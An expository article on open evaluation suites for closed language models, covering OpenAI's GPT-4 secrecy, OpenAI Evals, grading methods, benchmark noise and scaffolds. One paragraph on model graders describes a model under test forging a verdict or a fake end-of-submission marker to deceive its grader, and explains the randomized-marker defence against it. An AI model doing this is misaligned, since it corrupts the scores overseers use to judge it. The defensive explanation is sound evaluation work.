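# Open evaluation suites as an alternative to disclosing model internals

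## What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 and what it released instead

An open evaluation suite is publicly shared software for testing language models, usually with a public collection of tests. Anyone who can send text to a model can use one, even without knowing how the developer built the model. This matters more now that the companies with the strongest models publish little about how they make them.

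OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In its report on the model, the company declined to give GPT-4's size, training data or training method, but it released OpenAI Evals, a framework for testing such models without access to their internals.

### Weights, data and endpoints

A language model takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running it over a large body of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it, and follow its calculations step by step. The weights do not include a list of the training texts, so a developer can release the weights without disclosing the training data. "Internals" here means everything about a model that its developer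 has and outsiders lack: weights, training data, training records, and the unedited text in which newer models reason before they answer.

Most users reach a closed model through an endpoint, an online address that takes a prompt and returns an answer. Someone who can do only this has black-box access. Some endpoints also return log-probabilities, which give researchers useful information about the model's estimate of how likely a given piece of text is. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return log-probabilities or let users set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

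GPT-4 offered only black-box access. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives outsiders far more, but its developer may still keep the training data secret, as Meta has with its Llama models. A researcher can then inspect every number in the model and still not know whether a particular exam question was in the training data. Fully open models, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, come with their training data and training code as well as their weights.

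An eval is a test made of a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. In an example from an OpenAI guide, the model sorts IT support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other", and an answer passes if it matches the label a person gave. A benchmark is an eval, or a set of them, that people use to compare models. MMLU, which features heavily in the GPT-4 results, is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

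### The March 2023 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model itself in a few lines. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual neural-network design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) on publicly available data and data licensed from other companies, then adjusted it using human feedback. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as its reason for giving no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, amount of computation, dataset construction or training method.

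OpenAI gave two reasons, competition and safety, but did not say which omissions each explained. A reader of the GPT-4 report cannot tell, for example, whether OpenAI withheld the model's size for safety or for competition. Safety is a reason to keep details from people who might use them to do harm, while competition is a reason to keep them even from harmless rivals.

OpenAI also withheld details from the report's charts. It had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and one chart shows that the prediction was very close. But OpenAI scaled the computation axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, so readers can't tell how much computation the model took. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own internal code, so nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement.

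OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to make further technical details available to additional third parties. These third parties would advise OpenAI on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of more transparency, which is a narrower role than auditing. OpenAI did not name the third parties or set a date in this passage.

Most of the main text that follows is test results, and OpenAI announced Evals after the main tables. It described Evals as its framework for creating and running benchmarks "while inspecting performance sample by sample", and added that Evals worked with existing benchmarks and could track models already in use. In its launch post, OpenAI explained the purpose more fully. Evals would let anyone report shortcomings in the company's models to guide improvements. OpenAI used it internally to catch regressions, meaning things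 a new version does worse than the old one, and customers could do the same for their own products. The company also hoped that Evals would be used to crowdsource benchmarks covering as many kinds of failure as possible. As an example to follow, it included ten logic puzzles that GPT-4 got wrong.

These aims fit a company that wants bug reports and better tests. OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4 and released Evals on the same day, and covered both in the same report, but it did not call Evals a substitute for disclosure.

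It is hard to tell who first connected OpenAI's withholding of technical details about GPT-4 with its release of Evals. The digital humanities scholar Ben Schmidt was among the first to single out the non-disclosure passage, in a launch-day Twitter thread that he later reposted in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023). He objected to the secrecy over the training data. Fortune (2023) reported the missing technical details and the release of Evals in the same launch-day story without connecting them.

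Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Hugging Face, came closest to an early assessment of the report and Evals together. In *GPT4*, a post published soon afterwards in the newsletter Interconnects, he called the report a scientific dud and described Evals as a limp attempt to "trade community work for access to GPT4". On Lambert's account, outsiders supplied labour and got to use the model in return, but didn't learn how it worked. This criticism differs from the charge that OpenAI was substituting Evals for disclosure.

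The project's terms give this reading some support. According to the project's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, OpenAI staff review submitted evals when considering improvements to upcoming models, and OpenAI reserves the right to use the data to improve its service. The public gets information from the project, since anyone can run the tests and read the answers, but OpenAI also gets a good deal of it.

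### What became of OpenAI Evals

OpenAI has used the name Evals for both a public code repository and a service hosted on its platform, and only the service is closing.

The repository dates from January 2023, seven weeks before GPT-4 came out. People can still download it, run its tests with their own paid access to a model, and write new ones, but by late 2026 it had little activity. Enterprise DNA, which tracks software projects, counted 213 days since the last change to the code and no new release in 90 days. If that count dates from mid-November, like the latest of its other readings, the last change was in April. Star History's *openai/evals* also recorded no changes in the week around 22 November. Users were still interested in the project, and the number who had bookmarked it rose from 18,584 in July to 19,741 in mid-November. OpenAI also publishes tests of advanced models in a separate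 repository, *Frontier Evals*.

OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) dates the launch of the hosted service, which came later, to 2024. Customers uploaded test data, chose graders (the rules or models that decide whether an answer is correct) and read the results in a dashboard. OpenAI then added an interface for running the tests from a customer's own software, and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing* noted that it could also test other companies' models if they accepted requests in OpenAI's format. In October 2025 OpenAI added support for other providers' models within the platform itself. Lambert had written in 2023 that a tool from OpenAI for evaluating all language models would completely reverse the company's stance. The added support was a step in that direction, but it did not last long.

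On 3 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was winding down its Evals service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled existing evals to become read-only on 31 October and the dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November. A later version of the list shows the service as read-only, so the first step went ahead. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on 1 December, gave 30 November as the scheduled closing date. The service has very probably closed, but there was still no public confirmation in the first days of December.

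OpenAI points its users to Promptfoo, an open-source program that runs evals on the user's own computer. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells users to rebuild each eval by hand and then check it, because scores based on text similarity may differ in the new system. In general, an eval score depends partly on the software that produced it.

The shutdown matters less than it sounds for outsiders studying closed models, because the hosted service mainly helped customers check their own prompts and products, and an independent tester needs only an endpoint and some software. Still, a developer can close its own testing service whenever it wants, which is one reason to prefer suites that someone else maintains. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs many academic benchmarks through one program. Stanford University's HELM (Holistic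 Evaluation of Language Models) was designed to compare models under the same conditions on accuracy and on other qualities such as robustness and bias. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, maintains Inspect, which also handles tests where the model uses tools. The institute is still adding to the accompanying library of tests and released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November.

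### What OpenAI discloses now

The question would be less pressing if OpenAI had become more open since 2023. The best place to check is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the group behind HELM, gives developers a point for each fact they disclose from a long list.

The May 2024 edition assessed GPT-4. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the company earned 4 points out of 26 on the items about training data, the people who worked on that data, outside access to it, and computing. It earned them for describing how it curated the data, how it filtered out harmful content, what protections its data workers had, and whose hardware it used (Microsoft's). For about half of the 22 zeros, the assessors cited as evidence the sentence in the GPT-4 report where OpenAI said it would disclose nothing further.

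The December 2025 edition assessed o3 and o4-mini, two models OpenAI released that year. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* awards 1 point in total across the first 29 items, which again cover data and computing. OpenAI earned it by naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how website owners can block it. The assessors found no information on the size of the dataset, the amount of computation, the hardware or the energy used. OpenAI said its data came from public sources, partners, users and hired trainers, but the assessors judged this too unclear to count. They also marked the computing provider as undisclosed, although that item had earned a point for GPT-4.

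The drop from 4 points to 1 is not a precise measure of decline, because the index changed its items between the two editions and the models were different. But there is no sign that OpenAI became more open, at least up to the end of 2025. Both editions also included an item on whether any outside party had direct access to the training data, and OpenAI scored zero both times. That is weak evidence about whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise to third parties, since it could have briefed advisers in private without handing over any data.

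### From answers to performance in use

With so little disclosed, outsiders have to reason from what a model does when they test it, which takes several steps. For the GPT-4 report's headline result, OpenAI gave the model a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise, and graded its answers. The score was 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of human test takers. A reader might conclude from the score that GPT-4 had an ability, such as legal reasoning, and from the ability that it would perform well at a law firm.

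Evaluation therefore involves three inferences, from answers to score, from score to ability, and from ability to performance in use. Any one of them can fail while the others hold. A grader can mark a good answer wrong. A model can score well because the questions were in its training data, which OpenAI could check for GPT-4 but outsiders could not. And a model that can reason about law may still be of little help with clients whose problems are not framed as exam questions.

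A benchmark score can be an unreliable measure of ability even when nobody has made a mistake. In the GPT-4 technical report, the model solved 67% of the Python programming tasks in a benchmark called HumanEval. It also solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site Leetcode, and its rating on the competition site Codeforces put it below the 5th percentile. Current models do far better, but in 2023 the answer to whether GPT-4 could program depended on the test, and OpenAI's secrecy was not the reason. Knowing the training data would have helped to show whether the model had seen the HumanEval tasks before, but not which of the three tests was closest to a programmer's daily work.

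## How an open suite turns answers into a score

The step from answers to a score is the easiest of the three inferences to check, because an open suite performs it in code that anyone can read. It still involves decisions that a single percentage doesn't show. Many of them appear in spider-sql, an eval from the public OpenAI Evals repository. The model gets a description of a database and a question in English, and has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of databases. The 194 questions come from Spider, a 2018 dataset that pairs such questions with correct queries.

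### One run from start to finish

An eval starts as a file of samples, one per line. Each sample has an "input", the text the model receives, and usually an "ideal", the answer that counts as correct. In a walk-through for developers, OpenAI gives a sample about car manufacturing. The input contains a list of six tables with their columns and the question of how many car makers there are in Germany. The ideal is a query that joins the table of makers to the table of countries and counts the rows where the country is 'germany'.

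A short registry entry then links the file to a grading method. The entry holds the eval's name and version, a description, the location of the samples, the metric to report (here accuracy) and the template, which is a ready-made grading routine. In its guide to building evals (the software company Spice AI keeps a copy), OpenAI tells contributors to change the version whenever they change the eval, so that others can reproduce a result from the eval's name. OpenAI added a disclaimer to the spider-sql entry that a model judges the SQL without executing it and may mark correct queries as wrong or wrong ones as correct.

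The user starts the run with one command that names a model and an eval. The software passes each input to a completion function, which is code that takes a prompt and returns text. Spice AI's *The Completion Function Protocol*, another copy of OpenAI's documentation, specifies the result as a list of text strings, usually just one. The function may only call an endpoint, or it may wrap a chain of prompts or a model with tools. The pipeline needs only the returned text from the model, so it works on closed models.

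To grade an answer, the template for spider-sql builds a second prompt from the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, and sends it to a model for a verdict. The registry entry sets the grader to reason before deciding, which is the recommended setting. Portkey's *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, a guide from a company that sells software for managing language models, lists two other settings, one where the grader decides first and explains afterwards and one where it gives only the verdict.

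For its walk-through, OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2024 on 25 of the 194 questions. The software logged 75 rows of events, including the prompts and the model's answers. When asked how many countries exist in the car database, for example, the model wrote a one-line query that counts the rows of the countries table. The grader marked 20 answers correct and 5 incorrect, and the final report gave a score of 0.8. The run took about 20 seconds.

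The log also lists only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it seems to have graded its own answers, although OpenAI advises on the same page using a different model as the grader. If so, the score of 0.8 means that GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 20 of its own 25 queries, and nobody had run any of them.

### Graders that compare text

The simplest graders compare the answer with the reference character by character. An exact match requires the two to be identical. This suits the support-ticket eval, which has three fixed labels, but the answer "Hardware." fails because of the full stop.

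OpenAI Evals has three looser versions. "Match" accepts an answer that begins with the reference, "Includes" accepts one that contains it anywhere, and "FuzzyMatch" accepts an answer if either text contains the other. In OpenAI's example, the question is when Obama first won the presidency, and the reference is "2008". Match rejects the answer "Obama first won in 2008" because it doesn't begin with the year. Includes accepts it, but would also accept "either 2004 or 2008". FuzzyMatch would accept even "2", since "2008" contains it.

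A strict grader also needs an answer key without errors. *Prompt to review acceptance criteria for openai/evals PRs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces part of a submitted eval in which the model reads a line of Tang dynasty poetry and must reply with only the poet's name. One of the five answers shown is Han Hong, whose name is usually written 韩翃, but the key has 韩翊. A model that gave the usual form would get no credit.

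Newer suites compare answers less strictly. *Standard Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, describes one grader that ignores currency signs and thousands separators when comparing numbers, and another that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. Neither is much use for SQL. Programmers can write the same query in many ways, and an exact match on the German car makers question would fail a model for leaving out the spaces in the reference's "count ( * )".

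### Models as graders

A model can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, so suites use models to grade open-ended work. They usually give the grader a short list of verdicts. One OpenAI template for factual questions offers five: the answer contains less than the reference but agrees with it, contains more and agrees with it, contains the same details, contradicts it, or differs in ways that do not affect the facts. A fixed list suits models because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, they are better at choosing between options than at open-ended tasks.

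A model grader can still lack the information it needs. SQLite, the database program named in the spider-sql prompts, treats 'germany' and 'Germany' as different text by default. The prompt lists the columns of each table but not the contents, so a model answering the car makers question can only guess how the database spells the country. If it guesses 'Germany', a lenient grader will probably pass the query and a strict one will fail it, whereas running the query would show whether the guess was right.

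Errors in the reference answer can also lead to wrong grades. To save time, OpenAI suggests having GPT-4 write new samples, and the walk-through prints five of them. Two have the same question, about the average horsepower of cars made in the USA, and the same reference query. That query links cars to their makers through the wrong column, according to the prompt's list of how the tables connect. A grader that relied on it could mark a correct answer wrong. The 25-question run used the existing registry file, so these samples did not affect its score.

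Model graders are also inconsistent. UK AISI's *Model Grading* warns that graders often run at a non-zero temperature, so the grade for a borderline answer can change from one run to the next. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not always eliminate it. Inspect can poll several graders and use the majority grade. If the user names no grader, though, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers, much as seems to have happened in the spider-sql run.

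Finally, the model under test writes part of the text that the grader reads, so it could include a fake verdict or a line that appears to end the submission and start new instructions. Inspect's default prompts now surround each part with markers that contain a random code. The software generates this code after the model has answered, so a forged marker cannot contain the right one. The software also reads only the last verdict in the grader's output. However, the codes make every grading prompt slightly different, so grading the same log again may not give exactly the same grades.

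### What grading errors do to a score

Two numbers describe a grader's reliability. Sensitivity, s, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct. Specificity, c, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If the model's true accuracy is p, then:

observed score = p·s + (1 − p)·(1 − c)

The first term is the share of answers that are correct and accepted by the grader, and the second is the share that are wrong but accepted. If s = 0.95 and c = 0.85, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.71, and a model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.63. Both scores are close to the models' true accuracy, but the gap between them is 8 points instead of 10.

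Rearranging the formula gives (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)·p, so this grader multiplies every true difference by 0.95 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.8. It would give a perfect model 95% and a model that was always wrong 15%. A tester who knows s and c can solve for p, so an observed 80% would correspond to a true score of about 81%.

All this assumes that the grader is equally strict with both models. Suppose it is stricter with the better model, with s = 0.90 and c = 0.90, and more lenient with the weaker one, with s = 0.95 and c = 0.75. The better model then scores 66% and the weaker one 67%, so the ranking is wrong. This could happen if the grader gives higher marks to a particular style of writing, or if one of the models grades its own answers.

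Finding s and c takes human judgement. OpenAI's guide recommends that contributors of model-graded evals include "choice labels", the verdicts that a person thinks the grader should have reached. A second eval then measures the rate at which the grader agrees with these labels, which should be close to 1.0. But this rate combines the two kinds of error, so a tester should report s and c separately. With the grader above and a model that is right 70% of the time, agreement would be 92%, even though the grader passes 15% of wrong answers.

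### Running the code

For programming tasks, it is better to run what the model wrote. For spider-sql, a tester could run the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compare the results. This would settle the 'germany' question and accept any correct way of writing the query, but it would occasionally pass a wrong query that happened to return the right number on that data.

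SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark that grades by execution. Its problems come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user describes a bug in a post called an issue, someone writes a change to the code that fixes it, and the program's maintainers merge the change. SWE-bench takes such cases from 12 popular Python projects, and a later subset, SWE-bench Verified, keeps 500 that human reviewers had checked.

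Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe what happens to each problem. The model receives the project's code as it stood before the fix, plus the text of the issue. It doesn't see the original fix, called the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. It writes its own change, and the benchmark software applies that change and runs two sets of tests:

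- The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code because of the bug, and must now pass.
- The pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code, and must still pass. They catch a change that fixes the bug but breaks something else.

The model has to pass both sets of tests to get credit. Its fix can be quite different from the original programmer's, since the tests check how the program behaves and don't compare the model's code with the gold patch.

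Running tests replaces the grader's opinion with the test writer's, so the error formula still applies. A test that demands a detail the issue never mentioned will reject good fixes, which lowers s. A test that covers too little will accept bad ones, which lowers c. SWE-bench has some tests of both kinds. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this is partly because people wrote the issues, code and tests to collaborate with one another, not to test a model. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because they increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training.

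### Prompts and the extraction of answers

The score also depends on the wording of the prompt, which changes the model's answers. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, often won't answer a bare question, so testers put worked examples before it to give the model a pattern to continue. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from an online textbook, gives the customary numbers as five examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tester chooses the number of examples, which ones to use, and the layout.

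Chat models need fewer examples, but they are still sensitive to instructions. In 2023 a contributor called hbVLMedia submitted a set of mathematics and physics puzzles to OpenAI Evals, with one prompt telling the model to give only a number and "no explanation". OpenAI's reviewer objected that arithmetic is hard for models unless they can reason through the steps. The reviewer suggested asking for the reasoning first and then the final answer in square brackets, so that a substring grader could find it. Together, these changes would probably raise the model's score without making it more capable.

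When a model is allowed to reason, its answer sits inside a long text that may also mention several wrong answers, so the software has to extract the right part. Some of Inspect's graders look for a fixed pattern, such as a last line beginning with "ANSWER:". If the pattern is missing, they mark the answer incorrect, even if the model solved the problem. Inspect records the reason as an invalid format, so a tester can see how much of a low score comes from models ignoring the layout.

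A minor setting can distort a score without anyone noticing. Portkey built a small eval that asks a model to list the countries mentioned in a passage. The model scored 76%, and Portkey offered three possible explanations: the wrong type of grading, messy test data, or a model that wasn't good enough. But Portkey's published code also limits each answer to 25 tokens, which might have lowered the score by cutting off long lists of countries.

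The best-known dispute over such choices concerned Meta's LLaMA models in 2023. Meta had reported that the largest model scored about 63% on MMLU, but it scored about 49% on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Hugging Face found that three public programs for running MMLU worked differently. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave the letters A, B, C and D. Stanford's HELM had the model write its answer and checked which letter it chose. EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it. The prompts also differed slightly. The model scored about 64% with the first two programs and 49% with the third.

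The choice of program also changed the ranking, even though the weights and questions stayed the same. Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored about 53% to LLaMA's 49% on the harness, but about 56% to LLaMA's 64% on the original code.

### Scoring without log-probabilities

Two of those three methods need log-probabilities. To score a complete answer, the software adds up the log-probability of each token given the question and the tokens before it:

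log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token i | question, tokens 1 to i − 1)

For each answer option, the suite multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens, then picks the option with the highest total probability. With this method, unlike reading the model's text, the model cannot fail by phrasing its answer badly. However, the tester must choose whether to compare total probabilities or averages per token. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.25, while an answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each has only 0.13, because longer answers multiply more numbers below 1. If the tester uses the average per token instead, the longer answer wins.

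Testers often can't score a closed model by log-probability, because the method requires the probability of text that the tester supplies, including options the model would never have written. An endpoint that returns log-probabilities only for the model's own output isn't enough, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't return any. Inspect's graders for this method also work only if the model's provider returns log-probabilities for the prompt. A tester can estimate the probability of a single letter by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but measuring an option with a probability of one in a thousand would take thousands of requests. In practice, people score closed models on the text the models generate. If an open-weight model is scored by log-probability and a closed one by its text, the difference between their scores can therefore come from the scoring methods as well as the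 models.

### Scaffolds

Tasks like those in SWE-bench take many steps, and a model alone can't open a file or run a program, so it works inside a scaffold. This is software that gives the model tools, keeps track of what it has done, and sometimes lets it try several times. One scaffold, SWE-Agent, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors.

Brand and Denain, who published their analysis with the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, concluded that performance on SWE-bench Verified depended on the scaffold as much as on the model. They give three examples:

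| Model | Score with one scaffold | Score with another |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom scaffold) |
| GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's own setup) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) |

DeepSeek's model leads GPT-4o by 24 points when both use Agentless. Comparing Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek with the Agentless figure for GPT-4o would make the two models look equal. Scores differ between setups partly because some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's setup correctly, which ended the attempt. Developers also tune their models for some scaffolds more than others, and a scaffold that generates several solutions and picks the best will score higher but cost more to run.

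Current models are far better than these, and the size of the effect may have changed, but outsiders still face the same problem. If a developer reports 70% with its own scaffold and an independent tester gets 62% with a public one, the tester has not shown that the developer exaggerated. Both scores can be right because they come from different combinations of model and software.

### How tests got into the public registry

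OpenAI described its public collection of tests as a "registry of challenging evals" and selected them for difficulty. According to the form that hbVLMedia filled in, a submission "must fail on GPT-4", and OpenAI would probably reject any on which GPT-4 scored above 90%. Most contributors didn't yet have access to GPT-4, so they tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo and OpenAI ran GPT-4. The reward for contributing was access to GPT-4, as the early description in OpenAI's *Evals* shows. According to the forum post about acceptance criteria, 462 submissions were open and only a handful were getting any feedback.

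This is a sensible way to collect a model's weaknesses, but it makes the registry a poor sample for comparing models. Suppose GPT-4 and a rival each solve 800 of 1,000 tasks, and 100 of the tasks they fail are the same. On the 200 tasks that GPT-4 failed, GPT-4 scores 0% and the rival 50%, even though they did equally well on the full set. OpenAI's rule was milder, since it applied to whole evals and allowed scores of up to 90%, but it still makes GPT-4 look worse on the registry than it is, along with models that make similar mistakes. The bias could be reversed for later OpenAI models, because OpenAI wanted the evals to help it improve its models.

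The rule also favoured faulty questions. A good model fails a question with a wrong answer key, so the question looks challenging. If 5% of submitted questions had wrong keys and GPT-4 failed all of those plus 20% of the sound ones, about a fifth of the questions it failed would be faulty.

OpenAI's reviewers caught some of these. In one of hbVLMedia's puzzles, an ant crawls along a rubber rope that stretches faster than the ant can walk, and the solver has to say whether the ant will ever reach the end. The answer key was "8.9 10^43421", roughly the number of years the ant would need, but the question called for a yes or no and contained no reference to years. The reviewer asked for a correction, and OpenAI merged the revised submission in June 2023.

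### What outsiders can check

Because the tests are public, outsiders can do the same kind of checking. Anyone who reads Chinese can spot the poet's name in the forum post, and anyone who knows SQL can find the bad join in GPT-4's samples. Hugging Face could explain LLaMA's two scores because all three programs were public and it was able to run each on the same weights. An outsider who thinks a grader is too harsh can replace it, regrade the same answers, and publish both results.

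This last step also requires the answers to be public, which an open suite doesn't guarantee. The software saved the log of OpenAI's spider-sql run to a temporary folder on the tester's computer, and the walk-through prints only part of it. Spider's databases are freely available, so a reader with the full log could run all 25 queries and count how many were right. Without the log, a reader can repeat the test on whatever models OpenAI still offers, but can't check the 0.8 score from that run.

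## Sampling error, changing endpoints and retired models

Even a full log of the spider-sql run would only show how GPT-3.5 Turbo did on those 25 questions. Someone who reads the score of 0.8 probably wants to know how well the model writes SQL in general, and the 25 questions are a small sample of what a tester could have asked. The answers came from whatever system OpenAI was running behind its endpoint that day in March 2024. The score could have been different with other questions or on another day, however good the grader was.

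### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the n questions in a test are a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, and the model gets a share p of them right. The standard error is the typical distance between a score like this and the model's accuracy on the whole pool:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, so the margin is about ±3.5 points. The margin is about ±6.4 points for a score of 70% on all 194 spider-sql questions, and nearly ±16 points for a score of 80% on 25 of them. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

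The formula becomes unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evals with known true accuracies and found that the formula's error bars were usually too narrow. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 25 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula's error bar has zero width. The Wilson interval, an older method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, gives 87% to 100% in that case and 61% to 91% for the spider-sql run.

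Error bars are also too narrow when related questions are treated as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between scores within each group of questions, such as those about the same passage. For one Anthropic model on DROP, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, making the test about as precise as one with a tenth as many unrelated questions.

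All this concerns accuracy on the wider pool of questions, which the US standards agency NIST calls generalized accuracy. It calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions stay the same and the only uncertainty comes from the model answering differently each time. A result can therefore show that one model beats another on SWE-bench Verified without showing that it is better at fixing bugs in general. The wider pool may also be unusual. For the OpenAI registry, it is at best the kind of question that people submitted because GPT-4 got it wrong.

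### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 500 questions. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of those differences. This takes into account that many of the same questions were probably hard for both models. A tester who instead treated the two scores as unrelated would combine their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²) and get a margin of ±5.1 points on the difference, which would mean the 3-point lead could easily be chance.

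How much this helps depends on how often the models disagree. If A alone solved 30 of the questions and B alone solved 15, the margin shrinks to ±2.6 points and A's lead is probably real. If A alone solved 55 and B alone solved 40, the lead is still 3 points, but the margin is ±3.8. An outsider who has only the two percentages cannot tell these cases apart, which is another reason to publish the models' answers question by question.

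Even with pairing, many tests have too few questions to support the conclusions people draw from score differences. In an example that Miller considers realistic, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, while HumanEval has 164. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired comparison, or by 8 points in a paired one. With pairing and an average over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points is enough.

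### Running the test again

Averaging helps because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Wang separated this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions, and found that in paired comparisons the variation between answers was usually larger. It is also the part a tester can reduce by repeating questions. Miller works through a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain. Asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

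Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a substitute for repeated sampling, although it takes fewer runs. A model that would otherwise answer a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time may then always get it right, and one that would be correct 40% of the time may always get it wrong. The randomness then comes from the choice of questions, and repeating the same questions can't reduce it.

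Scores on long tasks vary more by chance, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't eliminate the variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run selected, while many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

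Scores also depend on the tester's computers. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. In Anthropic's February 2026 post *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited memory and processing power than under strict limits. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and some from approaches that only work on a large machine, such as installing a big software library. The effect on SWE-bench was smaller, about 1.5 points. Anthropic suggests treating leads of under 3 points with scepticism unless the testers document and match their set-ups. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used the same method to set the resource limits in version 4.0.

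Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the endpoint was slower when busy, though they did not measure this properly. Outsiders share the endpoint with other users, while a developer can set aside machines for its own tests.

### What can change behind an endpoint

Repeated runs average out random variation only if the system stays the same. Some endpoints accept a general name such as gpt-4, which the developer can point at a newer version. Others accept a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613, which should stay fixed. Even then, a provider can store the model's weights less precisely, which is called quantization and makes the model cheaper to run but sometimes worse.

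The software around the model can change as well. Most chat products put hidden instructions before the user's prompt, and filters may block or replace an answer. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that an outsider therefore can't attribute a closed system's behaviour to the language model inside it. A score can still describe the whole product, which may be all a customer needs, but it is weaker evidence about the model.

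Some of these changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. It also cites faults at Anthropic that year that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Routing, which decides which machine or model handles a request, can cause this kind of problem. A benchmark run during such a fault would mix normal and degraded answers into one score.

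### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes compared two snapshots of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5, from March and June 2023. In the first version of the study, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that the model had become worse.

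All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that knew nothing about primes would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and 0% if it always answered "composite" (not prime). In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the models were equally bad at the task and that only their default answer had changed.

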